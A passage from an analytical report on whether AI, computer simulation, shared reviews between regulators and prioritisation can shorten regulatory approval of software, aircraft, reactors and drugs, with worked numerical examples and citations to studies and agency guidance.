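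Two measures showed no sudden collapse in code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and soon after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so conditions there were unusually favourable.

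*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a larger study, measured how much of the extra work reached users. It compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers saved 180 percent more sets of code changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and issued 30 percent more releases. App stores gained many new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

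Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, so neither replaces the other well. If both had equal weight in their model, unlimited AI-written code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent without more human effort. That limit would loosen if AI also took over review, as it partly did at the company He and colleagues studied.

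Safety regulators could not simply copy that company's approach. The company chose how much human review to give up and would suffer much of the harm from its own mistakes, while a regulator protects people who had no part in the decision. Regulators also rely on evidence from drug companies and aircraft makers, which may have a strong reason to present it favourably, whereas the company's developers and reviewers work for the same employer.

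Mistakes are also easier to find and undo in software. A developer can often reverse a bad change within minutes, and a company that makes thousands of changes a month can quickly see whether AI review is missing more mistakes. A regulator may approve a few dozen drugs a year, and a rare side effect may appear only after many patients have taken the drug, so the regulator might not find out for years that its reviews had become worse.

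## Can analysis and simulation replace physical tests?

Even if reviews were instant, companies would still have to wait for the tests that regulators require. Simulation already replaces some of those tests, mostly for small changes to designs that engineers have tested before. It is much less reliable for new designs, and it can do little to replace tests that track what happens over several years.

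### What regulators require of a simulation

A typical crash simulation divides a structure into many small elements and calculates, in small time steps, how each one pushes on its neighbours. The results can be wrong because the software solves its equations inaccurately or because the equations describe the world badly, and regulators ask for a separate check on each.

*Verification* checks that the computer solves the equations correctly. Engineers run the software on problems with known answers, then repeat the real simulation with smaller elements and shorter time steps. If the result barely changes, the original elements and steps were small enough. *Validation* compares the model with physical experiments. A verified model can still fail validation, for example because its equations leave out how a material tears.

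EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed memorandum on the structures of large aircraft, distinguishes validation from calibration, which means adjusting a model to fit measurements better. With enough adjustments, even a wrong model can fit the tests engineers have already run, so a good fit after calibration is weak evidence that the model will predict the next case correctly.

The company also has to estimate the model's uncertainty and define where it can be used. If the legal limit on a load is 1,500 pounds and a model predicts 1,490, give or take 100, the prediction doesn't show compliance. And a model validated for one kind of structure may be badly wrong about another.

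### Certifying an aircraft seat by computer model

American rules require manufacturers to show that a seat protects its occupant in an emergency landing. They usually do this by strapping a crash-test dummy into the seat and stopping the seat abruptly. The rules also allow "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat", according to the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012).

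FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) explains how to certify aircraft seats by analysis. The FAA issued the current version in November 2024. According to Sassofia's *EASA Aircraft Seat Certification Considerations* (2022), EASA also accepts the 2018 version. The manufacturer first physically tests a baseline seat, from which it will derive a family of similar seats. It then models the seat and the dummy and compares the model's results with those tests. The table gives the main default tolerances, which the manufacturer and the FAA can agree to change.

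| Measure | Legal limit | Largest gap between model and test | Recommended ceiling for the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the lower spine | 1,500 pounds | 10 percent | 1,430 pounds |
| Head injury score | 1,000 | 100 points | 890 |
| Load on the thigh bone | 2,250 pounds | 10 percent | None given |

The ceilings are below the legal limits because physical tests vary. When laboratories repeat a seat cushion test under tightly controlled conditions, the spine load still varies by about 125 pounds either way. Taking that 250-pound range as six standard deviations gives a standard deviation of about 42 pounds. In a normal distribution, 95 percent of results are below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the ceiling is

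1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds

A known error in the model can lower the ceiling on predicted loads further. With one of the two approved types of dummy, if the model predicted 1,350 pounds and the test measured 1,400, the manufacturer may rely on the model only for designs with a predicted load of 1,380 pounds or less.

A validated model has a narrow range of use. Tests of a four-legged seat can't validate a model of a three-legged one, and forward-impact tests can't validate predictions about vertical impacts. The FAA does not accept validation against another model. If nothing broke in the physical tests, the agency has little confidence that the model can predict when something will break. A manufacturer that changes its software version or computer system should validate the model again.

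Once the FAA accepts the model, the manufacturer can skip dynamic tests for many later changes, such as different frame dimensions or materials. It still needs physical tests for the baseline seat, for significant changes to how the seat attaches to the floor, and probably for any change that makes the dummy's head hit something much faster. It can also use a model to find the worst case among many cabin layouts, but must then test that case physically.

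When the FAA proposed the rule for small aeroplanes in 1986, it saw too little data to let analysis replace tests, and it did not publish guidance on the method until 2003. Farina (2012), in *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods For Aircraft Seat Certification*, reported that only two companies had recently tried it at the FAA's Los Angeles office. They hoped to shorten development and run fewer expensive tests, but companies like these could already deliver a new seat configuration in as little as three months, and modelling their existing designs took a long time. Farina gives no measured saving.

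Physical tests aren't perfectly reliable either. In one of Farina's examples, a seat passed the company's own test, then failed when the FAA came to watch.

### Certification by analysis for whole aircraft

Apart from seats, the best-known case is the antenna cover that airlines add to the top of an aircraft for satellite communications. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers have certified large antennas by analysis since the early 2000s. The FAA and EASA accept airflow simulations as evidence that the cover won't cause excessive vibration. But Bekemeyer and colleagues, who work for NASA, Boeing, Airbus and the German aerospace centre DLR, find that aircraft certification as a whole still relies on physical tests.

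American rules require manufacturers to test an aircraft's structural strength unless they have shown that their analysis is reliable, according to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014). EASA decides case by case, based on how far the design, materials and flight conditions differ from those of earlier aircraft, and how much experience it has with the applicant and the applicant's software.

*A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery 2021), written for NASA, set out a 20-year vision for wider use of this approach. Juan Alonso, a Stanford engineer and co-author, told Button in *Aerospace America* about a year later that for many flight conditions the models were not accurate enough to replace tests, and that nobody knew their margin of error. Flight tests for certification typically take 12 to 18 months, and Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, expected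 simulation to eventually replace half of the test conditions.

Gregg's figure is a forecast, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much time certification by analysis has saved on an airliner. Flying half as many conditions might save less than half the time, if the remaining ones take the longest. Even halving the 787's flight testing would raise the growth rate by only about a tenth at today's speeds, as calculated earlier.

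Alonso also suggested that a simulation should show with at least 99.9999 percent certainty that an aircraft meets a safety threshold. Flight tests alone can't meet that standard, because they would need about three million trials without a failure under the sampling rule used earlier for AI decisions. Physical certification relies on safety margins instead. For example, a wing expected to carry at most 2.5 times its normal load must survive 3.75 times its normal load. Alonso's other suggestion, that simulations should be as good as the flight tests they replace, is more reasonable.

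Simulations have had particular trouble predicting maximum lift, which a wing reaches just before it stalls. Manufacturers need this figure to calculate an aircraft's minimum take-off speed and the length of runway it needs. NASA has been trying to predict maximum lift to within 5 percent, which would put the stall speed within about 2.5 percent, because stall speed varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists at a May 2025 workshop saw substantial progress, but that nobody had yet shown that the leading method could predict the behaviour of an aircraft shape that researchers had not already used for validation. The participants did not consider such simulations ready to be the basis for certification.

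*Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues, 2024) predicts wider use between 2040 and 2050 if researchers overcome the remaining obstacles. AI has improved a great deal since then and could bring better software much sooner. But some of the obstacles involve a shortage of test data, and collecting more data requires running more tests.

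DLR has compared simulations of Airbus A320 flaps with existing test results and found that the method worked, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026). Markus Fischer, who helps lead DLR's aeronautics research, said companies have to test more at the beginning to gain trust. The first programmes to use certification by analysis may therefore save little or no time.

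Simulation can also prevent delays without replacing any tests. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a certification flight, killing all four people on board. Investigators concluded that a simulation could have shown beforehand that the planned take-off speed could not be achieved. The G650 received its certificate about a year late.

### Why new designs benefit least

At low angles, a wing's lift rises almost in proportion to its angle to the oncoming air. A model fitted only to those angles would predict that lift keeps rising. At a steeper angle, the wing stalls: the air separates from it and lift falls. Measurements at low angles don't show where this will happen. Engineers know about stalling and allow for it, but their model of a new kind of design may leave out an effect they don't know about.

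Faster computing doesn't fix equations that leave out something important, because every simulation that uses them will leave it out too. It would let engineers explore many more conditions and correct errors that come from using too coarse a model. Alonso thought that specialised chips could cut a 48-hour simulation to less than a minute, and that running 100,000 simulations could become normal.

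AI models trained on simulations can inherit the simulations' errors. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026), a dataset of simulated airflow around aircraft at high lift, reports reasonable agreement with experiments on one landing configuration, but cautions that this doesn't establish the same accuracy for every other shape in the dataset. Under the FAA's approach to seats, an AI model that matched such simulations perfectly would still need validation against physical tests.

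Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at EASA, told Button that the more a design differs from what the agency knows, the more testing it needs. Simulation therefore saves more testing on new versions of existing products, which regulators can already approve relatively quickly, than on entirely new designs, which are the most likely to bring large improvements.

Production of the American F-35 fighter started before testing was finished. *Certification by Analysis (CbA)*, a blog post by the simulation software company ESRD, argues that officials allowed this because they trusted simulation too much. In 2011 the head of the programme called the early start a miscalculation, because fatigue testing and analysis were revealing so many potential cracks that production had to slow down. Since analysis also helped to find the cracks, the case is stronger evidence against starting production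 early than against simulation.

### How simulation affects reviewers' workload

Running fewer tests shortens the approval delay, but approval capacity depends on how many hours each review takes. Reviewers can often tell fairly easily whether a seat has passed a physical test, but to judge a simulation they have to examine the software, the material data, the assumptions and the validation tests.

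Regulators have sometimes lacked the expertise to assess simulations. Farina reported in 2012 that the responsible FAA branch in Los Angeles had no experience with seat models and did not know the agency's own guidance well, nine years after it was published. Doeland said that EASA did not know enough to judge some software and lacked the resources to learn. EASA has instead encouraged software developers to write their own quality standards. It also has more confidence in widely used programs, because their users are likely to find the errors.

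The effect on capacity depends on how often companies reuse a model. Suppose a reviewer needs 100 hours to assess a physical test, 300 hours to assess a new model, and 50 hours each time the company uses that model again. After five applications, either method has taken the reviewer 500 hours. If the company keeps using the model, the regulator can eventually handle almost twice as many applications of this kind. But if every application comes with a new model, capacity falls to a third of what it was with physical tests.

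AI tools could help reviewers check the files, but they could also help companies build many more models. A regulator could limit the extra work by approving a simulation method once and letting many companies use it for similar products.

### Nuclear fuel

A new reactor fuel has traditionally taken two decades or more to develop and qualify. Developers put samples in a test reactor, leave them there for years, and then cut them open to see how they have swollen, cracked or released gas. Simulation has to predict how these changes affect one another.

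Bekemeyer and colleagues say that certification by analysis is already common in the nuclear industry. But the report they cite is about the American nuclear weapons stockpile, so it doesn't show that regulators accept reactor fuel without irradiation tests.

*Accelerated fuel qualification* combines simulation with faster, smaller experiments. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, has tested fuel rods that are thinner than normal. If a cylindrical fuel pellet has radius R, generates heat at a rate q per unit of volume and conducts heat with conductivity k, its centre is hotter than its surface by

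qR² / (4k)

A pellet half as wide can therefore generate heat four times as fast per unit of volume with the same temperature difference. At that rate, it uses up its fuel four times as fast, so a six-year test would take 18 months.

However, some changes depend on elapsed time as well as on how much of the fuel has reacted. Gas in the thinner pellet has a quarter as long to move through the material, and the metal cladding has a quarter as long to corrode. Developers have to calculate corrections for these differences, and they need some full-size fuel irradiated at normal speed to check the corrections.

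### Drugs and medical devices

The FDA finalised guidance in 2023 on how far device makers can rely on computer models. The company must specify the question it will use the model to answer. It then considers how much the model will influence the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A model that provides the only evidence that a heart valve won't break needs much stronger validation than one that helps choose which valve to test.

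In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, starting with monoclonal antibodies, drugs modelled on immune system proteins. It wants companies to use more computer models and lab-grown human tissue, and aims to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. One proposal would shorten some six-month monkey studies to three months if earlier results raised no concerns.

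That could save up to three months, or nothing if the company was running human trials at the same time. Better predictions of toxicity might also prevent trials of drugs that would have failed. But the plan concerns animal tests, and human trials take up most of the development time after those tests.

### Could parallel experiments shorten testing?

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, co-author of the model of explosive growth discussed earlier, debated whether AI would make testing much faster. Clancy argued that research often has to wait for diseases to progress or for rockets to be built and launched. Besiroglu replied that companies could launch tens or hundreds of rockets at about the same time instead of redesigning one after each failure. He also argued that AI could design more informative experiments and replace some experiments with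 accurate simulations.

A simple example shows how much time parallel testing can save. Suppose engineers want to find the highest temperature a part can survive for a year, to within 1/1,024 of the possible range. Each test shows only whether the part survives at one temperature. Each round of m simultaneous tests divides the remaining range into m + 1 equal parts, so k rounds shrink the uncertainty by a factor of (m + 1)^k.

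| Time needed | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 10 |
| 5 years | 3 | 15 |
| 2 years | 31 | 62 |
| 1 year | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Halving the time takes only five more tests, and cutting it to two years takes about six times as many tests as running them one at a time. Besiroglu acknowledged that parallel testing could be wasteful, but expected a richer economy to pay for it if testing had become the bottleneck. The table supports his view, except that no number of tests can reduce the time below a year.

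The example also assumes that the engineers know what to vary. A rocket's first failure might show that they had been worrying about the wrong part. If they have built a hundred rockets with the same flaw, they learn little more from testing the other 99. Parallel testing works best when engineers can list the plausible designs in advance.

Clancy called many of Besiroglu's arguments "pretty speculative", including those about parallel experiments and simulation. He argued that nobody knew how much AI could learn in these ways. Simulation has worked for seats, antennas and the A320's flaps, so Besiroglu's general idea is sound for familiar products. But the 2025 workshop's finding about unfamiliar aircraft shapes suggests that Clancy's doubts were reasonable for new products.

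### Waits that calculation cannot remove

Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. An industry that doubled its output every year would grow 8- to 16-fold in that time.

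An earlier trial of rentosertib lasted 12 weeks, which is too short to show how a slowly progressing disease will develop. The main trials of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, measured patients' lung capacity over 52 weeks.

More hospitals can speed up a trial's recruitment but not the follow-up of each patient. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and follows each of them for a year. If it recruits 30 a month, it finishes after 32 months. At 300 a month it finishes after 14, and even with instant recruitment it would take 12.

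Researchers could shorten the follow-up by measuring something that changes sooner, such as a substance in the blood that predicts later lung capacity. They would first have to follow patients long enough to show that the prediction is reliable. Trials of later drugs that work in a similar way could then use the shorter follow-up, but a drug that works differently might improve the blood measurement without helping the lungs.

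Long-term ageing raises the same problem for machines. Engineers can often speed it up by heating a material or by bending a wing thousands of times in quick succession. This works if the faster process causes the same damage as normal use, but it can miss damage that takes time, such as corrosion that weakens a joint while the aircraft flies.

A regulator can let companies start selling a product before such tests are complete. American aviation rules allow the FAA to certify an aircraft while its full-scale fatigue test is still under way. Until the test ends, no aircraft in service may fly more than half as many cycles as the test aircraft has completed. The test can therefore take years without delaying the first deliveries.

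This is riskier in a fast-growing industry. If the fleet doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large by the time the first aircraft are five years old. A fault that appears only after five years would then affect many more aircraft, almost all of them too new to show it yet.

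## Can regulators rely on each other's approvals?

A company that sells a product in several countries often has to prove the same things to several regulators. Some regulators now use each other's work, and in the best-documented cases reviews have taken between 19 and 70 percent less time. But regulators as a group can decide on more designs this way only if they take turns doing the first review, and this is a one-time gain.

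### Four ways to share a review

Suppose five regulators each review the same 100 designs a year, and each review takes 1,000 hours. Together, the regulators spend 500,000 hours a year deciding on 100 designs. The table compares this with four ways of sharing the work, using made-up but plausible hours.

| Arrangement | What the regulators do | Total hours per design | Designs decided a year |
|---|---|---|---|
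| Separate reviews | Each does everything | 5,000 | 100 |
| Exchange of information | Each does its own review, but saves a tenth of the time by reading the others' questions and findings | 4,500 | 111 |
| Joint review | They divide 900 hours of common work, and each spends 250 hours on discussion and national rules | 2,150 | 233 |
| Reliance | One does a full review, and the other four each spend 200 hours checking it and applying national rules | 1,800 | 278 |
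| Automatic recognition | One does a full review, and its approval is valid in all five countries | 1,000 | 500 |

A perfect division of labour would therefore free five times the capacity for distinct designs, but even a little rechecking removes much of the gain. If n regulators share the work and a follower's check takes a fraction f of a full review, capacity is multiplied by

n / (1 + (n − 1)f)

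With five regulators, a check that takes a tenth as long as a full review reduces the gain from 5 to 3.6. The gain can't exceed 1/f, where f is the time a check takes as a fraction of a full review, however many regulators join. It also can't exceed the number of regulators that would otherwise have reviewed each design.

If applications doubled every year and approval capacity otherwise grew by 5 percent a year, a fivefold increase in capacity would delay the cap by two and a half years.

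### Aircraft

When an American manufacturer wants to sell an aircraft in Europe, the FAA certifies the design and EASA then validates the FAA's certificate. For European aircraft sold in the US, EASA certifies and the FAA validates. EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures* distinguishes a streamlined validation from a technical one, and some approvals need no validation.

The agencies extended the simpler routes in 2017. Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017) reports that each would accept all of the other's repair design approvals, and that the last restrictions on accepting standard equipment would end. Piston engines and propellers got a basic route. AviTrader (2017) reports that in certain cases the importing authority could issue its own type certificate without a technical review.

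Each agency lists subjects it wants to examine again for large aeroplanes. EASA (2025) added three subjects to its list in December 2025: multicore processors, system safety requirements, and how manufacturers classify the hazard of leaving the runway. The FAA's list for European aeroplanes includes significant differences between the two sets of standards.

EASA and FAA's *EASA/FAA Validation Improvement Roadmap* (2018), a presentation from August of that year, set the goal of accepting as many of each other's approvals as possible "without any technical assessment". The first 737 MAX crash came two months later. According to the training company Sassofia (2026), EASA has since become much more involved in new Boeing programmes such as the 777X, especially in flight controls, avionics and human factors. Sassofia's account is not official, but it is consistent with the growing attention to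 system safety in EASA's list.

Although the agencies retreated in some areas, EASA and FAA managers agreed to rely more on each other in lower-risk projects for small aeroplanes and helicopters, so that their specialists could concentrate on innovative and higher-risk ones. The agreement therefore saves the least work on a new airliner, which takes the most work to certify.

### Medicines

The FDA started Project Orbis in May 2019 to let companies submit cancer drugs to several regulators at about the same time. The FDA says the program covered 80 projects in its first three and a half years, with a median of three countries per application. About a third were new products, and most of the rest were new uses of existing ones. The FDA's *OCE Regulatory Programs 2024* reports 23 approvals in 2024, five of them for new products.

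Much of the time Orbis saves comes from companies applying sooner. IntuitionLabs' *Project Orbis* summarises a study by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator. For Orbis drugs, companies applied in Switzerland a median of 33 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 168 days for other drugs. The Swiss review took a median of 236 days instead of 314. The time from FDA application to Swiss decision was therefore roughly seven months shorter for Orbis drugs, and faster review accounts for about two and a half of those months.

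Even that may overstate the effect of sharing work. Orbis targeted drugs with a major impact on patients, according to an FDA history of its oncology programme, and regulators might have reviewed those drugs faster anyway. Swissmedic also groups different arrangements under the Orbis name. According to Atiek, in *Project Orbis*, Swissmedic received 68 applications between 2020 and June 2024. Some arrived within 30 days of the submission to the FDA, which allows a joint review, while others arrived only after the FDA had made its decision, which is closer to reliance.

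Sharing reviews can't help a country where companies don't apply for approval. Ringger and Wissinger found in *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies* that approvals by the European, Swiss, Canadian, British and Japanese regulators had declined relative to the FDA's. They examine American policies that tie domestic drug prices to prices abroad. Such policies could give a company a reason to delay selling in a country with low prices, even if that country's regulator works quickly.

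The Access Consortium divides work among the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. Its members agreed in March 2026 to improve how they share this work, according to *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing* (2026), published by the UK regulator, the MHRA.

The MHRA also has its own reliance scheme, the International Recognition Procedure, which began in January 2024. The MHRA still makes the final decision, according to Eglovitch (2024), *UK’s MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*. The MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* sets a limit of 60 days for the faster route, Recognition A, and 110 days for Recognition B. Companies that rely on an approval by the EU's regulator can expect the faster route because that regulator's requirements resemble Britain's, according to Pink Sheet's *UK’s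 International Recognition Procedure*.

In 2025 the MHRA took an average of 53 days for the faster route and 99 for the slower one, according to the trade journal IPI (2025). Applications for established medicines through the ordinary national route took 176 days. These figures leave out the time a company first spends getting approval abroad.

The advantage of recognition is less clear for new drugs. In September 2026 the MHRA took a median of 86 days to decide national applications for new active substances, less than the 2025 average for Recognition B. A company with a new drug might therefore get a British decision sooner by applying directly, though one month may include very few such drugs. The MHRA approved 921 medicines through all routes in the year to March 2026, including 39 new ones.

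### Reactors

American and Canadian regulators began working together on the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, in 2022. NRC's *Collaborative Projects* lists joint work on the reactor's fuel, containment and steel-and-concrete building structure. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) joined in 2024, the year the three agencies signed a wider agreement on advanced reactors.

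Canada licensed construction of the first BWRX-300 in April 2025. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*, a Canadian official said the collaboration cut the assessment from the typical 32 months to 26. The 32-month figure comes from other projects, so some of the six-month difference may have other causes. Fletcher (2026) reports in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* that the NRC has since approved construction of a BWRX-300 in Tennessee.

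Britain benefited less from the collaboration. ONR finished the second step of its assessment in December 2025, but the government's nuclear company had not chosen the BWRX-300 for its first small reactor project. ONR therefore greatly reduced its role, according to its *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026). Regulators avoid duplicating work only when companies pursue the same design in several countries at compatible times.

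In September 2025 the American and British regulators made more ambitious commitments. They aim to review reactor designs within two years and license sites within one. Each will lead on parts of a review, and when one regulator has already assessed a design, the other will accept as much of that work as it can.

So far Britain has mostly changed its procedures. Its nuclear regulators published a policy on using foreign assessments in May 2026 and plan to issue full new guidance in spring 2027, according to ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that in September the regulators told ministers what else they had changed or intended to change.

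The first real tests have just begun. The British review of Natrium began in June 2026, and in September the government told regulators to start assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*). The NRC has already approved construction of a plant of each design. It issued the permit for the Xe-100 plant, at a Dow chemical site in Texas, on 9 November (Patel 2026, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*). If the British reviews take two years, both will finish by late 2028.

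Holtec's SMR-300 is a harder case because British regulators had no complete foreign review to use. ONR's *Holtec SMR-300 Step 2 GDA statement* records that no regulator had formally assessed the design before. Britain and the United States have now made the SMR-300 a pilot for closer cooperation, with Holtec's planned plant in Michigan as the reference design.

In a statement reproduced in nuclear-news' *US/UK collaborate for nuclear “race to the bottom”?* (2026), the campaign group Beyond Nuclear argues that cutting reviews from three or four years to two puts exports ahead of unresolved safety questions, and that a company's first reactor is a poor choice for such an experiment. Removing duplicated work does not in itself make a review less thorough, but a fixed deadline could if a new design raises more questions than reviewers can answer in two years.

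### What stops regulators from accepting each other's decisions?

None of these schemes comes close to a fivefold gain. The next table shows the gain each would bring if one of five regulators did a full review and the other four cut their hours of work in the same proportion as elapsed time. Elapsed time is only a rough guide to hours of work, because files often sit waiting.

| Scheme | Reduction in review time | Capacity of five regulators compared with separate reviews |
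|---|---|---|
| BWRX-300 review in Canada | 19 percent | 1.2 times |
| Project Orbis in Switzerland | 25 percent | 1.2 times |
| UK Recognition B | 44 percent | 1.5 times |
| UK Recognition A | 70 percent | 2.3 times |

Followers still check so much partly because of the law. According to *Leveraging international regulators’ assessments*, the British policy that ONR, the Environment Agency and NRW published in May, nuclear regulators "cannot simply adopt another regulator’s decision or judgement". International conventions require each country to have an independent nuclear regulator, and British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A foreign approval can be evidence that a design meets this standard, but automatic recognition would need a change in the law.

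Under the policy, how much regulators check a foreign assessment depends on how much of it they can see, how closely the other country's standards and methods match their own, and how serious and novel the hazard is. ONR had already used similar criteria for Holtec's fuel and control rods. These matter greatly for safety, but they are standard designs used in many reactors, so ONR mainly checked that they would stay within their proven limits. Reliance saves less time when a design is less familiar. The BWRX-300's building used a construction method new to British reactors, so ONR sampled the American and Canadian work in more depth, held workshops with both regulators and examined subjects those regulators had not yet covered.

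National liability similarly limits reliance on foreign approvals. A company that builds a reactor in Britain must still make a safety case for its site, and remains legally responsible for it. British regulators are accountable for trusting a foreign review, and if something went wrong, they would struggle to justify to the public having done no checks of their own. This is a good reason for some checking, but not for repeating the whole review.

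Confidential data seems easier to handle when the applicant cooperates. The MHRA accepts a foreign assessment only if it is complete, in English and unredacted except for personal information. According to the British nuclear policy, a heavily redacted report will save little work. Companies own much of this information and want the approval, so they have a reason to let regulators share it. Governments may still object. Pink Sheet's *Project Orbis Nears 30 Approvals In Oncology; Could China Be Added?* reports that tensions between the US and China could keep China out of Orbis indefinitely, despite high interest from drug companies.

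### Could one regulator's mistake spread?

The two 737 MAX crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the faulty assessment was American. If regulators relied more on each other's approvals, more countries would be exposed to errors of this kind.

Suppose a design has a dangerous fault, and a full review has a 2 percent chance of missing it. If five countries automatically recognize one regulator's approval, there is a 2 percent chance that all five approve the design. If their five regulators instead review it independently and act on each other's warnings, the fault gets through only if all five miss it, and the chance of that is about three in a billion. Real reviews are much less independent, because they use the same company's tests and reviewers may share the same wrong assumptions. But a second review can still catch many faults that the first one missed.

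Concentrating expertise could also make the first review better. A regulator that reviews every new gas-cooled reactor will learn more about them than five that each review one occasionally. ONR, for example, benefited from Canada's detailed study of the BWRX-300's shutdown systems. If specialisation halved the chance of missing a fault, the average number of countries exposed would halve too, but any fault that was missed would still reach all five countries at once.

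Brief checks by followers may be the best compromise. If each of four followers independently catches 30 percent of the faults that the lead regulator missed, and warns the others, the chance of a fault getting through falls from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. In the earlier example, those checks added 800 hours to the original 1,000. The lead regulator would have to catch about three quarters of its own mistakes to do as well with the same 800 hours. Followers probably help most by checking what the lead regulator did not, as ONR did with the BWRX-300's building.

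### Does reliance add capacity or move the queue?

The gain in capacity also depends on how the regulators divide the full reviews. If the five share them evenly, each fully reviews about 56 designs a year and checks the other 222, for a total of 278. If four of them always wait for the fifth, the group can decide only the 100 designs that the fifth can review. The four save 80 percent of their hours, but companies get no more designs approved than before.

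Relying on another regulator's approvals could even lengthen delays. Suppose companies have 150 new designs a year and used to apply first in different countries. If they all now apply first to the regulator that the others follow, and it can review only 100 designs a year, its backlog will grow by 50 a year and the other four countries will have to wait for its decisions.

Cancer drugs come close to this pattern. According to the FDA's history, many agencies lack the staff to keep up, so they wait for the FDA's approval and then use its reviews. Project Orbis brings some of them in earlier, but the FDA still does its own review and must coordinate with partners in several time zones. About 40 percent of its oncology office's workload of new drugs and new uses was referred to Orbis, according to the 2023 figures. Orbis has helped patients elsewhere get drugs sooner, but there is little sign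 that it lets the FDA review more of them. An official in Australia, one of the partners, said in 2022 that Orbis had exceeded expectations in bringing applications forward, but that resources and review processes remained a challenge (Pink Sheet's *Australian Regulator On The Highs & Lows Of Project Orbis*).

Followers could add capacity by lending reviewers to the leader or by leading the reviews of some products. The American and British nuclear regulators, the NRC and ONR, have committed to dividing reviews in this way. ONR planned to brief the NRC on its assessment of the SMR-300, which the NRC had yet to review. A follower that instead cut staff to match its lighter workload would save money but gradually lose the experience it needs to lead a review or notice a leader's mistake.

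## What does putting some applications first achieve?

A regulator that can't review every application promptly can start with the most valuable ones. In the example below, this more than doubles the value of what it approves in a year without raising the number of approvals. Applicants without priority wait longer, and priority gives no advantage once everyone has it. Like priority, a review deadline doesn't itself add capacity, but it may lead a regulator to hire people, demand better applications or check less.

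### Ten applications and three places

Suppose ten companies apply in the same year and the regulator has time to review three of them. The table lists the applications in the order they arrive. The expected benefit is the product's yearly value to the public multiplied by its chance of approval, and the bid is the most the company would pay for a review this year.

| Application | Expected benefit ($ million a year) | Bid ($ million) |
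|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 60 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 100 | 12 |
| F | 15 | 20 |
| G | 12 | 2 |
| H | 40 | 15 |
| I | 10 | 5 |
| J | 30 | 6 |

If the regulator takes applications in the order they arrive, it reviews A, B and C, which have a combined expected benefit of $88 million a year. If it selects the most valuable, it reviews C, E and H, and the expected benefit is $200 million a year. If it sells the three places to the highest bidders, it reviews E, F and H, and the expected benefit is $155 million a year. The company behind F might bid the most because its product would take sales from a rival, even though it would do little more for patients than the rival's product does.

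The sale also raises $47 million. If the regulator could spend the money on a fourth review and sold that place too, C would win it and the total would rise to $215 million, more than selecting by value achieves. So selling places can achieve more than selecting by value, but only if the money pays for more reviews.

The gain from selection lasts only as long as the shortage does. If no more companies apply, the regulator finishes all ten applications in the fourth year whatever order it uses, and selection only brings the larger benefits sooner. If ten similar applications arrive every year, selection gives $200 million of new benefits each year, while reviewing in order of arrival gives an average of $90 million. The regulator would never review Application A, which was first in line, because three better ones would arrive every year. Even this permanent gain is a level effect, unless the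 pool of candidates keeps growing, as in the earlier model of selection.

### How much longer do the others wait?

The regulator described earlier, with capacity for 120 applications a year and 114 arriving, keeps each applicant waiting 58 days on average before a review starts. Suppose it now gives priority to a share p of applications and always takes those first. If u is the share of capacity in use, here 0.95, the average waits are

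priority: w / (1 − pu)

ordinary: w / ((1 − pu)(1 − u))

where w is 2.9 days, the average time before the reviewer finishes the case already on the desk.

| Share of applications with priority | Priority wait (days) | Ordinary wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58 |
| 10 percent | 3 | 64 |
| 50 percent | 6 | 110 |
| 90 percent | 20 | 399 |
| All | 58 | – |

The average over all applicants is 58 days in every row. When a tenth of applications have priority, the rest wait only six days longer. When half have priority, the ordinary wait nearly doubles. At 90 percent, the few ordinary applicants wait more than a year, and priority applicants wait much longer than they did when few had priority.

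These figures apply when all reviews take about the same time. If they don't, putting the short ones first lowers the average wait. If one review takes a month and another takes a year, the applicants get answers after 1 and 13 months when the short review goes first, and after 12 and 13 months when the long one does. The best ranking is therefore by expected benefit per hour of review, not by benefit alone.

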